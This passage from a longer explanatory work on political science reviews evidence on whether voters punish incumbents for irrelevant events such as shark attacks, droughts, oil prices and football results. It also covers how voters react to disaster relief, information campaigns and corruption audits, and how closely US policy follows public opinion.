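The election returns are consistent with this account. In 1913 Seaside Heights held its first elections and voted heavily Republican. That year, fewer people voted in Seaside Park and the Democratic share there rose by 10 points, as one would expect if a group of Republicans had stopped voting in the town. Nobody has produced a record of where those few dozen people voted in 1912, but the circumstantial evidence is strong, and Achen and Bartels are probably right on this point.

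The town evidence as a whole is still weak. Fowler and Hall extended the comparison to all four shore counties, with 34 beach towns and 33 near the beach, and found that Wilson did 0.4 points better in the beach towns, effectively no difference. He also gained ground in both of the Matawan municipalities where people had died. Achen and Bartels had excluded Matawan because it was not a beach resort and its electorate had grown a good deal. They question how Fowler and Hall sorted towns in the other three counties, citing Neptune Township, whose only stretch of shore was a Methodist camp that discouraged ordinary holidaymakers. But they offer no estimate of their own for those counties. If lost tourism explains the swing in Ocean County, a similar swing ought to appear in the other three.

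### What the placebo tests show

In a drug trial, some patients take a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. If a third of them seem to recover, a similar recovery rate among patients on the real drug isn't evidence that the drug works. Researchers can test a statistical method in a similar way, by applying it to cases where the supposed cause was absent. Any effect it finds there is a false alarm, and the more false alarms there are, the less reason there is to trust the method elsewhere.

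Fowler and Hall took 20 states that have both coastal and inland counties. They dropped every election in which the state had had a fatal shark attack in that presidential term or the one before, which left 593 contests. In each one they compared the change in the coastal counties' vote with the change inland, much as Achen and Bartels had done for New Jersey. If the method were sound, about 5 per cent of these comparisons should have shown a significant difference, but 27 per cent did. In 32 per cent, the gap was at least as big as the 3.2 points in New Jersey.

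The false alarms are so common because votes in neighbouring counties do not move independently. The usual calculation treats four shore counties as four separate pieces of evidence, but they may share a railway, a fishing trade, newspapers and a dislike of the same tax, so anything that affects one is likely to affect the others. If the price of fish collapses, all four may swing against the president together, and the calculation will greatly overstate the statistical significance of the swing.

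Achen and Bartels's original calculation implied that chance would produce a gap this big less than 1 per cent of the time. Fowler and Hall put the figure at about 32 per cent. Achen and Bartels point out that false positives include gains as well as losses for the president's party, and that a significant loss on the coast would appear by chance only about one time in seven. That is fair, but it is still far more often than their original calculation implied.

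They also say that "placebo" is the wrong word, because coastal and inland counties differ in ways that affect votes. The difference between New York City and upstate New York is a familiar example. They argue that evidence that other factors sometimes shift coastal votes doesn't show that the sharks had no effect in 1916, and that a critic who thinks something else was responsible should say what it was.

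Gelman thinks this misunderstands the test. Fowler and Hall do not need a rival explanation, because they claim only that a gap of this size is too common to be good evidence that sharks made a difference. Gelman puts the burden of proof on Achen and Bartels, who made the surprising claim.

However, the placebo tests controlled only for the previous vote, with no equivalent of the control for machine counties or the omission of Essex. A more careful analysis of each state might raise fewer false alarms. Achen and Bartels make this complaint but do not report the false-alarm rate with better controls.

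The two error rates lead to very different conclusions. Suppose a reader first thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the attacks had reduced Wilson's vote on the shore by about three points. If they had, an estimated loss of 3.2 points or more would come up about half the time. If the attacks had no effect and the original calculation were right, a loss that big would come up less than one time in 200, so the reader should now be more than 90 per cent sure that they reduced his vote. But if a loss that big comes up about one time in six without any effect from the attacks, which is roughly half of Fowler and Hall's 32 per cent, she should be only about 26 per cent sure, and should still think the claim is probably false.

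### How much of the realist case rests on the sharks

Gelman took the shark study seriously when he wrote about it in 2012. He later wrote on the politics site Good Authority that the replication crisis had changed his mind. In that crisis, psychologists and other social scientists found that many published results did not hold up when researchers repeated the studies. He does not think Achen and Bartels were foolish, since they used the standard methods of 2002. Fowler has suggested that the two sides agree on what would count as irrational voting before collecting the data, so that nobody could choose the method after seeing the result. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026), in *American Politics Research*, revisits the attacks and the tourist trade.

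Most of what Achen and Bartels say about democracy does not depend on whether the shark attacks changed votes. Their evidence on party loyalty and election-year income comes from other data. The shark study was their most vivid example of blind retrospection, and the one other writers repeated, but it is now a weak example. Achen and Bartels say the important question is how many elections irrelevant events influence, and they point to their study of drought and rainfall over the whole twentieth century, which covers far more cases than one summer in New Jersey.

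Even if Achen and Bartels's estimate is right, it would have given Wilson little reason to govern differently. He won re-election anyway, and he lost New Jersey by far too much for a three-point loss in four shore counties to have made the difference.

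## Droughts, oil prices, football results and disaster relief

Shark attacks emptied the New Jersey shore only once, so researchers cannot repeat that test. Droughts, oil shocks and football games recur in every election cycle, and they affect some places and not others largely by chance. Researchers can compare hundreds of elections to better test whether voters can tell a government's luck from its merit. Gray Davis, a former governor of California, doubted that they could. He told his successor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, that a governor needed "rain in the north and a strong economy" and could do nothing about either.

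### Wet and dry years in presidential elections

Achen and Bartels tested the effect of rain on the 26 presidential elections from 1900 to 2000. They used a US government index of moisture for 344 areas, covering every state except Alaska and Hawaii. On this index zero is ideal, negative numbers mean drought and positive numbers mean too much water. For each year they added up an area's monthly readings from May to October and dropped the minus sign, so that a severe drought and an equally severe wet spell got the same score. They then averaged the areas in each state. The typical state scored 11. A score of 24 means conditions averaged "extreme" over the six months, and about one state in 25 scored higher in any given year.

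To test whether bad weather cost votes, they first predicted the vote share of the president's party in each state from its share there in the previous two elections, the proportion of people living in rural areas, and whether the state was in the South. They then checked whether the party fell short of the prediction in states with high scores on the index. It fell short by 0.06 percentage points for each point on the index, or 0.7 percentage points in a typical state and about 1.5 in extreme conditions.

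The estimate is imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for a typical state runs from a loss of 1.3 points to no loss. When Achen and Bartels counted all four years of a president's term, giving each year twice the weight of the one before, the typical loss rose to 1.1 points and became statistically significant. Droughts in the first half of a term had no consistent effect.

These figures also compare real weather with a perfect score of zero, which states almost never get. Because every president faces some bad weather, an incumbent's luck depends on how much worse the weather is than usual. By these estimates, an incumbent loses about 0.4 points in an ordinary bad year, one standard deviation worse than average.

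The choice of comparison matters most for Achen and Bartels's best-known drought claim. They estimated that the effect in 2000 was almost four times as strong as the century's average. They concluded that the weather reduced Al Gore's vote by 2.7 points, or 2.8 million votes, and lost him seven states, any one of which would have made him president. Bartels repeated the 2.8 million figure in The American Prospect's *Election Hell* (2012), during a drought in the summer before Barack Obama was re-elected. But the figure compares Gore's actual vote with what he would have won under "ideal climatic conditions," a phrase of Bartels's quoted in Grist's *Drought means bad news for Obama*. By the index, the weather in 2000 was only about 10 per cent worse than the century's average. Compared with average weather, the same estimate implies that Gore lost roughly 250,000 votes nationally. He lost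 Florida by 537 votes, so many small effects could have changed the result there.

The effect also varied widely between elections. Almost half of the estimates for single elections are more than twice the average, and a few are five times as large. The rest must be near zero or favour the president's party, or the average would be higher. Achen and Bartels accept this but maintain that voters "punish most of the time." Some of the variation may come from how well governments handled the drought, which would make the punishment less blind.

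Achen and Bartels considered whether a drought might teach voters that they need more help from the government, which should move them to the left. Voters in Nebraska did move left in the 1890s, but in the Dust Bowl of the mid-1930s, with a left-wing government in power, voters moved right. Achen and Bartels infer that after a drought people simply vote against whoever is in office. The pattern would also fit voters who use a drought to judge the incumbent's competence, as in the model by Ashworth and colleagues, since an incumbent of either party can be incompetent.

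### Governors and the price of oil

The economist Justin Wolfers studied elections for US governors in *Are Voters Rational*, first circulated in 2002. His first result is that voters sensibly judge their state's economy against the national one, so a governor gets little credit for growth that the whole country shares.

Comparing the state's economy with the country's is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't remove all the luck. Suppose a state's economy always moves twice as far as the nation's. When the country grows by 2 per cent, the state grows by 4, and voters who subtract the national figure credit the governor with 2 points she did nothing to produce. When the country shrinks by 1 per cent, they blame her for an extra point of decline. Wolfers found that voters in such states re-elected governors in national booms and dismissed them in recessions. Voters in oil-producing states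 tended to keep their governors when the price of oil rose and remove them when it fell. He called voters "quasi-rational" because they make some allowance for luck but keep making the same mistakes.

Some evidence indicates that voters in such states are more careful than this suggests. Ebeid and Rodden (2006), in *Economic Geography and Economic Voting*, reasoned that voters who use the economy to judge competence should do so only where state policy could plausibly affect it. They found that governors' electoral fortunes depended less on the economy in states that rely on farming and natural resources. This is compatible with Wolfers's result, because voters in an oil state might give a governor less credit for growth than voters elsewhere would, but still too much when oil is expensive.

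Voters outside the United States seem to make similar mistakes. Daniela Campello and Cesar Zucco found in 2013 that world commodity prices and US interest rates predicted the political success of leaders in Latin America. Bartels found that after the financial crisis of 2008, voters in rich democracies punished governing parties for a shrinking economy whether or not other countries had done worse. Unlike the voters Wolfers studied, they did not compare their own economy with others, perhaps because people hear less about foreign economies than about the rest of their own country.

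Achen and Bartels think it makes little difference to democracy whether such voters are doing their best with limited information or just venting frustration, since the incumbent loses for the wrong reason either way. But the difference does affect what might help. Better reporting could help voters who don't know that oil prices explain their state's boom, though it would do little for voters who are only angry. Leigh and Wolfers (2002) wrote about the subject for newspaper readers in *Oil prices may make US voters swing*, just before an election in which 36 states chose governors.

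### College football

Voters might reasonably connect a governor with jobs or a president with drought relief, but football results tell them nothing about either.

Andrew Healy, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported in 2010 that college football results affected how people voted. They studied elections for president, senator and governor from 1964 to 2006 in the teams' home counties. If the team won in the ten days before the election, the incumbent's party gained an average of 1.6 points in the county, according to LegBranch's *Two of my Favorite Things* (2010). For elections from 1985 onwards, they could also use betting odds to distinguish surprising wins from expected ones. They thought winning put people in a good mood, which made them kinder to whoever was in office.

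Anthony Fowler, one of the critics of the shark study, and Pablo Montagnes liked the football study's design but suspected that its result was a false positive. There were few games to study, the effect seemed unlikely in advance, and a journal would probably not have published a finding that football made no difference. In 2015 they tested what else should be true if the effect were real. It should be stronger where people care more about college football, stronger in the team's home county than elsewhere in the state, and stronger when the incumbent was standing again. Professional football should have a similar effect. None of these predictions held up, as they explain in *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, on The Journal of Politics blog.

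One of the original researchers replied, in a message that Gelman (2015) published in *Are you ready for some smashmouth football*, that these tests changed the scope of the finding but did not show it was wrong. The researcher pointed out that places near the home county also responded to the team's results, and that the critics had apparently classed Texas as a minor football team. These are reasonable objections to particular tests, but a real effect should have passed at least some of them. Mood also cannot easily explain an effect whose strength is unrelated to how much people care about football.

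Malhotra and Mo then repeated the analysis with Matthew Graham and Gregory Huber, extending it to 2016. They published their plan in 2018, before analysing the data. The estimates became weaker, but most were still in the expected direction, as Fowler acknowledged in Statistical Modeling's *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes* (2022). Graham and colleagues concluded that the evidence broadly supported the original finding.

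Fowler and Montagnes objected that most of the data in the new analysis came from the old one. To use invented numbers, if 1,000 old cases give an average gain of 1.6 points and 400 new cases give an average loss of 0.5, all 1,400 together still give an average gain of 1.0, which looks like support for the original finding. When Fowler and Montagnes looked only at elections that the original study had not covered, most of the estimates were in the opposite direction from that finding. They also ran simulations and found that Graham and colleagues would have been very unlikely to get results this weak if football had the effect reported in 2010.

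Graham and colleagues answered in *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies*. They accepted that the evidence was weaker than earlier research had suggested, but said the critics exaggerated how weak it was. They preferred to use all the data and concentrate on the tests with the best theoretical motivation. They also counted 1980 to 1984 as new evidence, because the original study had not used betting odds for those years. Fowler and Montagnes responded that the original study had already used the same games and votes without the odds, so any fluke in them would appear again. They added that, under the 2018 plan, those years were part of the original sample.

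Fowler and Montagnes have the stronger argument, because a researcher checking whether a result was a fluke needs data from elections that were not used to find it. A football effect of 1.6 points is now very unlikely. The tests do not rule out a much smaller effect, but that would matter little to any incumbent.

Graham and colleagues also repeated the drought study and a 2010 study of tornadoes by Healy and Malhotra. In *Irrelevant Events and Voting Behavior*, they report that all three studies held up well in some respects and poorly in others, and that they could have made any of the three look false by choosing tests after seeing the results. Fowler and Montagnes interpret the same drought and tornado results as signs of false positives or overestimates. For droughts, overestimation seems more likely, since the original average was barely distinguishable from zero and the unusually large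 estimate for 2000 has attracted most of the attention.

### How voters judge the response to a disaster

Governments cannot prevent storms, but they can decide how to respond. In early 2008 floods damaged homes in Pontiac, Illinois. The governor, Rod Blagojevich, asked President George W. Bush to declare a disaster, which would have let victims receive federal money, and Bush refused. Under US law only the governor can request a declaration and only the president can grant it, so attentive voters should be able to tell which of them to blame.

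Gasper and Reeves tested this in *Make It Rain* (2011), using elections for governor from 1970 to 2006 and for president from 1972 to 2004 in more than 3,100 counties. They measured storm damage, disaster declarations and refusals in the six months before each vote, and compared each county with its own record at other elections. The table gives the estimated change in vote share, in percentage points.

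| What happened before the election | Incumbent governor | President's party |
|---|---|---|
| Storm damage of $20,000 per 10,000 people | −1.3 | −0.25 |
| President declared a disaster in the county | +4.0 | +0.5 |
| President refused the governor's request | +2.7 | −0.9 |

Voters punished both the president and the governor for the weather, but a disaster declaration usually gained them more votes than the weather had lost them. When the president refused a governor's request, the governor gained votes and the president lost them. Voters seem to have noticed who asked for help and who refused it. They may not have worked this out for themselves, since a governor whose request fails has good reason to complain to the newspapers.

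The estimates for damage are harder to believe. By Gasper and Reeves's figures, a governor loses a full point for damage of $1,950 per 10,000 people, or about 20 cents each. This result depends on their logarithmic scale, which treats a rise in damage from $1 to $1,950 the same as a rise from $1,950 to $3.8 million. The estimated reward for declarations is also uncertain. When a presidential election took place at the same time, governors lost votes where there had been a declaration. Reeves has also found that presidents are more likely to grant aid to closely contested states, so the places that received it were not chosen at random.

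Some voters do try to separate the event from the official. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the political scientists Glenn Abney and Larry Hill found that the mayor did no worse in flooded precincts than in dry ones. Some of the people they interviewed were indignant that anyone would base their vote on a hurricane. Others did not know whether the mayor or the federal government should have built better levees. The mayor had also personally rescued people from their rooftops, which may have helped him.

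Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending with county votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes from money spent on relief after a disaster, but not from money spent on preparing for one. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A president who wants votes therefore does better to pay for repairs after a flood than to strengthen the levee beforehand. The finding also casts some doubt on the idea that a disaster shows voters which officials prepared for it, though voters might still notice an unusually well-run defence.

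Shawn Cole, Healy and Eric Werker found a similar mixture in India by comparing rainfall and relief spending with election results. Ruling parties lost votes when there was too much or too little rain, but they lost fewer if their government responded vigorously. Voters responded only to the weather and relief of the year before the election, and governments gave more relief in election years.

The Indian and American evidence suggests that elections do give officials an incentive that a ruler who cannot lose office lacks, which is to help people after a disaster. This incentive is strongest just before a vote, and elections give officials little incentive to prevent the damage.

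### How often such effects could change a result

An event that hurts an incumbent changes who wins only if it erases her lead. Elections for US governors are often not close. Between 1988 and 2003, the Democratic share of the two-party vote lay between 40 and 53 per cent in the middle half of contests, so in at least half of all contests the winner had 53 per cent or more. The standard deviation was 12 points. The table gives a rough estimate of how many contests each effect would decide, assuming that incumbents' shares follow a bell curve centred on 50 per cent with the same standard deviation. The first row uses the presidential estimate for droughts, because Achen and Bartels did not study governors.

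| Event | Change in the governor's statewide share (points) | Contests it would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme drought or wet spell, compared with typical weather | −0.8 | About 1 in 40 |
| Football win, at the original estimate, in a county with a tenth of the state's voters | +0.16 | About 1 in 190 |
| President refuses the governor's request for aid | +2.7 | About 1 in 11 |
| Disaster declaration in every county | +4.0 | About 1 in 8 |

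The two effects that could decide the most contests are both reactions by voters to something officials did. These effects are less certain than they appear in the table, and few disasters reach every county in a state.

A small shift in votes can more easily change the result of a presidential election. In four of the seven from 2000 to 2024, less than 3 points separated the two main candidates in the national popular vote. An event that moved 1.5 per cent of voters from one to the other would have closed that gap. But a drought is usually regional, so it would have to hit closely contested states to change the result.

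In the earlier worked example, an incumbent stopped making an effort once bad luck decided more than one election in three. Droughts and football results decide far fewer than that. Achen and Bartels would answer that these are only two of many kinds of luck, and that in their models even fairly small amounts of randomness do serious harm. Economic luck supports their case better. A fall in the oil price or a national recession can affect every voter in a state at once, and Kramer's figures show how strongly votes follow the economy. When she takes office, the governor of an oil state can't know what oil will cost four years later, and she can't change the price by working harder.

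## Experiments on how voters judge performance and use information

Nobody knows exactly how good the governor of an oil state is, so researchers can disagree about whether voters judged her fairly. In a laboratory game, researchers set the incumbent's quality themselves, so they can check whether players judge it correctly.

### A game with a right answer

Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz published three such experiments in 2012. Online participants received a series of payments from a computer-run "allocator" that stood in for the government. Some allocators paid more on average than others, though each payment varied by chance. At a set point, participants chose whether to keep their allocator or replace it with an unknown one. The payments were worth real money, so participants earned more if they kept generous allocators and replaced stingy ones. The researchers told them to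 give every past payment equal weight.

Averaging all the payments is the best rule because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over a longer record. Suppose a typical replacement averages 10 tokens a round, the current allocator's true average is 11, and individual payments have a standard deviation of 2. Participants who average 16 payments will wrongly replace the allocator about 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 16 per cent if they average only the last four.

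Many participants didn't follow the rule. Some knew about the choice well in advance, while others learned of it only shortly before making it. The second group gave too much weight to the most recent payments. People who expect to judge performance may keep something like Fiorina's running tally, while the rest may rely on what they remember.

In another experiment, a lottery unrelated to the allocator affected participants' winnings, and its result influenced whether they kept the allocator. Huber, Hill and Lenz also found that rhetoric, like that of a campaign, could make participants care more about recent payments and less about the overall record.

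The lottery finding is hard to explain away because a lottery, unlike the hurricane in Ashworth and colleagues' example, reveals nothing about the person in charge. But the players had just seen the lottery's outcome and had little else to think about, and the later football studies suggest that an equally irrelevant event changes few votes, if any, in real elections.

### Why voters judge by the last year

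Achen and Bartels found that voters focus on election-year growth. Voters might have a reason for this, such as believing that a president's policies take time to work. Or they might want to judge the whole term but lack the figures. Better information would help only in the second case.

Healy and Lenz (2014) tested these explanations with surveys and experiments in *Substituting the End for the Whole*. When they asked Americans how they judged a president's economic record, most said they gave all four years roughly equal weight, with a little extra for the recent ones. Healy and Lenz then showed participants graphs of the economy in each year of a term, without naming the president. Participants rated the economy much more highly for Bill Clinton's first term than for Jimmy Carter's term, although total growth was higher under Carter.

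Yearly figures make this mistake easy. An economy that grows by 4, 4, 3 and 0 per cent in successive years ends up 11.4 per cent larger, while one that grows by 1, 1, 2 and 3 per cent ends up only 7.2 per cent larger. But the second looks better to anyone who focuses on the final year.

After more than two dozen studies, Healy and Lenz concluded that people replace a question they can't easily answer with an easier one. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this attribute substitution. In his research on colonoscopies, patients remembered the procedure as less painful if it ended with an extra period of mild pain. News reports give voters the latest figures for jobs and income but rarely the total since the president took office, so voters use the recent figures without noticing. Participants stopped favouring the final year when Healy and Lenz gave them the total.

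This is good evidence that voters who judge by the last year don't do so on principle, but showing them a total may work less well outside the experiment. Participants may take the total as a hint about which number matters. In a campaign, each party would publicise whichever figure suited it, and many voters would distrust a figure that favoured the other side.

Lenz also looked for the same habit in a YouGov poll during the 2012 campaign. He asked people to rate the economy in 2009, 2010, 2011 and "these days", and then over the whole period since 2008, on a four-point scale. A one-point difference in their rating of the economy "these days" went with a 0.44-point difference in their rating of the whole period, compared with only 0.15 points for 2011. The pattern remained after he controlled for party loyalty and approval of Barack Obama. But Lenz pointed out that some respondents may have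 taken "these days" to mean most of Obama's term, and that a survey like this can't establish causation.

Studying the same election, Hellwig and Marinova (2016) argue instead, in *When evaluating a president's economic performance, voters look across their entire record*, that voters are more misinformed than short-sighted. In the underlying research, *More misinformed than myopic*, voters could tell short-term from long-term comparisons but were no more accurate about one than the other. Which period they considered had no consistent effect on whether they held Obama responsible. The study covers only one election, so it can't show whether election-year growth matters more across many elections, and it doesn't refute the pattern in the national results. But it does suggest that Healy and Lenz's remedy is incomplete, because voters may also have the recent figures wrong.

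Evidence from other countries indicates that voters remember more than the final year. *Economic voting behavior* compares economic growth with the results of 595 elections in 70 countries between 1960 and 2020. Governing parties did better when growth was high in the election year, but growth in the best single year of the term mattered more. Less-educated voters relied more on the best and last years. Part of the best year's effect may come from growth over the whole term, since a term with one excellent year usually has good growth overall.

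If voters do look mainly at the end of a term, sanctioning works for only part of it. In the earlier worked example, a full term of effort was worth up to 3 to the incumbent and cost her 2. If only the final year counts, effort in that year still earns her the full benefit, at a quarter of the cost. Effort in the other three years earns her nothing unless its benefits last into the final year, as those of a new port might. Elections would therefore make her work for at least one year in four.

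She could also try to create an economic boom in the final year of her term. In 1971 and 1972 President Richard Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, who chaired the US central bank, to stimulate the economy. Nixon won re-election by a landslide, and critics blamed the policy for the high inflation that followed.

### Giving voters facts before real elections

Many charities and aid agencies assume that voters would hold politicians to account if they knew more about them. The National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy abroad, has invested in more than 15,000 civic groups around the world. Voters in poorer democracies often lack basic facts. In a survey in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, 80 per cent of parents with children in primary school did not know how the school had done in the latest national examinations, and a quarter did not know whether it had toilets.

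Earlier experiments on such campaigns had given mixed results, and journals are more likely to publish studies of campaigns that worked. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on Metaketa, a joint project meant to address these problems. Seven research teams planned trials in six countries, agreed on their measurements and analysis before they began, and promised to publish whatever they found. The trial in India fell through, leaving one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico, and two in Uganda.

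In each trial the researchers chose voters at random and gave them information privately, by leaflet, text message or video, within two months of an election. They told voters in Benin how active their representative had been in the National Assembly, and voters in Burkina Faso how good local public services were. In Brazil, Mexico and one of the Ugandan trials, they told voters about irregularities in how local governments had handled money. The other Ugandan trial covered candidates' policies and experience. The messages also compared the politicians with others in the region or country, so that voters could tell what counted as normal performance.

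Whether a fact is good or bad news to a voter depends on what the voter already believed. A woman in Benin who believed that her representative took part in debates much more than other members would be disappointed to learn that he took part only a little more. Someone who had thought him lazy would be pleased. In five of the six trials, the researchers therefore asked voters what they believed beforehand. The correlation between those beliefs and the facts was only 0.053, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship, so most voters had something to learn.

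The information made no detectable difference to how people voted. Across 24,007 observations, good news raised the share of people who said they had voted for the incumbent by an estimated 0.62 percentage points (95 per cent interval −1.95 to 3.19). Bad news also raised it, by an estimated 0.36 points (−2.80 to 3.51). Neither kind of news had a clear overall effect on turnout.

Dunning and colleagues then repeated the analysis in 18,886 versions, using choices that other researchers might reasonably have made. Good news had a significant effect on votes in 0.3 per cent of them and bad news in 0.6 per cent. Completing the Indian trial would probably not have changed the conclusion, because the combined effect of good news would have been significant only if good news had moved votes there by at least 17.2 points.

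But the trials could have missed a modest effect. They had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in the votes of about five people in every 100. The interval for the effect of bad news includes a loss of nearly 3 points, which would worry a politician in a close race.

Rational ignorance might explain why people don't look for such facts, but these voters received them without having to look. Some voters had trouble understanding the message. More importantly, the messages did not on average change what voters thought of the politician's honesty or effort, so they had little reason to vote differently. Dunning and colleagues checked several other explanations and found that the effect did not depend on whether voters trusted the source, whether they shared the candidate's party or ethnic group, or how competitive the contest was. Some politicians tried to undermine the messages, but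 the messages also had no effect where researchers saw no sign of this.

Dunning and colleagues conclude that the results cast doubt on models in which voters want information and use it to control politicians. The results are also relevant to Ashworth and colleagues' defence of voters, which depends on voters learning from what they see. But people who ignore a leaflet might still learn from a flooded street, because a flood is hard to miss.

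Some versions of the campaigns did better. In three of the trials the researchers also gave the information at public gatherings, where people could see that their neighbours knew it too. Good news then had a large effect, though most of that effect came from a single trial, and bad news still had no effect. In Benin the information worked better when the researchers also explained why a representative's work in the legislature mattered, or encouraged villages to coordinate. In one Ugandan trial, text messages about budget irregularities affected votes for district councillors but not for the chairpersons of the same districts. These results are worth testing in new trials, but with so many variations some would probably look successful by chance.

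### The audits of Brazilian mayors

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how randomly chosen municipalities had spent federal money, which gave researchers a test on a larger scale. The government published the findings and sent them to the media. Voters in some towns saw their mayor's audit before the 2004 local elections, while in others the audit came too late.

Ferraz and Finan (2007), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared these two groups. The late audits showed how corrupt a mayor had been before voters had the report, so Ferraz and Finan could compare mayors with the same level of reported corruption and see what difference publication made. *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, gives a sample of 373 municipalities.

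Ferraz and Finan found that the audits reduced an incumbent mayor's chance of re-election by about 20 per cent, for example from 40 per cent to about 32 per cent. The reduction was greater in towns with a radio station. This second result is less certain because the government chose the timing of audits by lottery, but radio stations were not randomly distributed. Towns with a station may also have been richer or had stronger opposition parties.

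### Why the audits worked and the leaflets did not

| | Metaketa trials | Brazilian audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the facts | Researchers, often with local organisations, using official and other records | Federal auditors |
| How voters heard them | Privately, by leaflet, text or video | Published reports, radio and other media |
| When | Within two months of the vote | At various times from 2003 until the 2004 election |
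| Subject | Legislative work, public services, budgets, candidates' policies | Corruption in the use of federal money |
| What researchers measured | Mostly what individuals said about their vote | Whether the mayor won |

Neither an official source nor the severity of the news can be the whole explanation, though severity probably matters more. Several Metaketa trials, including the one in Brazil, also used official audits, and voters who trusted the source reacted no differently from those who did not. A report that a mayor stole money from the health budget is more alarming than one that a legislator spoke slightly less often than his colleagues, but voters in the Metaketa trials also failed to react to news of financial irregularities.

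The most plausible difference is how widely people heard the news. When a radio station broadcasts an audit, people hear it several times, discuss it with their neighbours and know that others have heard it too. Rival politicians can use it in their campaigns, and the mayor's own party may drop him. A leaflet delivered to some households prompts little of this. An audit published months before the vote also leaves more time for these reactions than a message sent a few weeks before. Dunning and colleagues acknowledge that much larger campaigns might succeed.

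The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to, because a small change in votes can cause a much larger change in the chance of winning. On the bell curve used earlier for US governors, an incumbent with an even chance of re-election would have about a 40 per cent chance after losing 3 points of the vote. Ferraz and Finan found the same reduction, a fifth, for mayors. Bad news in the Metaketa trials could have reduced incumbents' vote share by up to 2.8 points, though the best estimate is close to zero. Brazilian mayoral elections may not follow the American curve, but the audits could still have removed a good number of mayors by changing few votes.

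### What changes over many elections

Experiments usually present one kind of information at a time, but voters may see unemployment fall in the same year that prices rise. *Processing macroeconomic signals* (2025) examines how voters respond to growth, unemployment, inflation and stock markets together, using election surveys as well as experiments in Germany, Sweden and the United States. It distinguishes voters' concern for their own finances from their concern for the country and for who gains or loses. For example, a voter with a secure job might dislike inflation because it affects her own finances but welcome low unemployment because it helps other people.

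Politicians also adapt, as Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita stress, while a computer-run allocator or a graph of past growth does not. If newspapers regularly published total growth, presidents might stop trying to time booms for the election, and the country could gain even if few voters changed their minds. But parties would also learn which starting date made their record look best. An hour-long experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

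The Brazilian audits were new in 2004, and the mayors then in office had made many of their decisions before anyone knew the auditors were coming. Later mayors, expecting exposure, could steal less or hide their theft better. Voters might also get used to reading about corruption and stop reacting. The vote loss in a single election is therefore weak evidence of how well repeated audits would discipline politicians.

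This also affects how to interpret the Metaketa results. If politicians knew that voters would get reliable reports before every election, some of the worst might behave better or decide not to stand. The reports would then change few votes, partly because there would be less bad news to report. The Metaketa trials were different, since they sent surprise messages once and found plenty of misconduct. To find out whether the threat of losing office improves conduct, researchers have to study what politicians do as well as how people vote.

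## How closely policy follows public opinion

Researchers can compare government policy with what people tell pollsters they want. In 1993, for example, pollsters asked Americans whether they favoured a fence along the entire border with Mexico. A researcher can look up the share in favour and check whether the government built the fence in the next few years. Over hundreds of such questions, she can measure congruence by counting how often policy matches the majority's view. She can also test whether proposals with more support pass more often. Researchers call this responsiveness too, although it compares different proposals rather than tracking one policy as opinion changes.

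Most of these researchers find some connection between policy and opinion. They disagree about how strong it is and about whose opinion counts.

### Gilens and Page's test of 1,779 proposals

The political scientist Martin Gilens and his assistants collected national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured or opposed a proposed policy change. For each question, he estimated the share in favour among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Gilens and Benjamin Page, used 1,779 of these questions, taking people at the 50th percentile to represent average citizens and people at the 90th to represent economic elites. Gilens and Page also recorded which of 43 interest groups supported or opposed each proposal. Most of the groups came from *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies,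 and the rest were business groups they thought *Fortune* had missed.

A proposal counted as adopted if the full change took place within four years of the survey, which happened in 588 cases, about a third. Gilens and Page then estimated how much the chance of adoption rose with each group's support, first taking each group separately and then all three together.

| Whose preferences | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient with the other two held constant |
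|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

A coefficient of zero means that more support from the group makes no difference to the chance of adoption. Average citizens seem to have a good deal of influence when considered separately, but hardly any once the calculation includes what the affluent and the interest groups want. Their coefficient is then 0.03, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Support from the affluent makes a large difference. A proposal had about an 18 per cent chance of adoption if one in five of them favoured it, and about 45 per cent if four in five did.

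Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy. Newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for their result.

### Getting your way without having influence

The word "independent" matters here because middle-income people and those near the top of the income scale usually want the same things. Suppose a government considers 100 proposals, and most affluent people and most middle-income people agree on 90 of them. Suppose also that the government does what most affluent people want four times out of five and ignores what middle-income people want.

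| | Proposals | Affluent get their way | Middle-income people get their way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The groups agree | 90 | 72 | 72 |
| The groups disagree | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| All proposals | 100 | 80 | 74 |

The government ignores middle-income people, yet they get what they want 74 per cent of the time. That figure alone could make them look powerful. Holding the opinion of the affluent constant shows that they are not, because the government adopts 80 per cent of the proposals that the affluent favour, whether or not middle-income people agree.

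Near-zero influence therefore means that if average citizens changed their minds about a proposal and the affluent did not, its chance of passing would stay about the same. Even so, *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (Gilens 2015) repeats the original article's point that ordinary citizens "often win the policies they want" because the affluent want them too. This kind of success does not depend on elections. A king's subjects would also have it if he happened to share their preferences, and would lose it if he changed his mind.

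The example also shows why this kind of influence is hard to measure. Only 10 of the 100 proposals show whom the government follows. If the government had decided those 10 by coin toss, the affluent would still have won at least 8 about one time in 18.

Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University, argued in 2015 that middle-income and affluent people agree more than Gilens had acknowledged. Suppose 72 per cent of middle-income people and 60 per cent of affluent people want more school funding, while 52 per cent and 40 per cent want a higher minimum wage. The groups differ by 12 points on each proposal, but both support school funding more. If popular proposals are more likely to pass, school funding has the better chance whichever group the government listens to.

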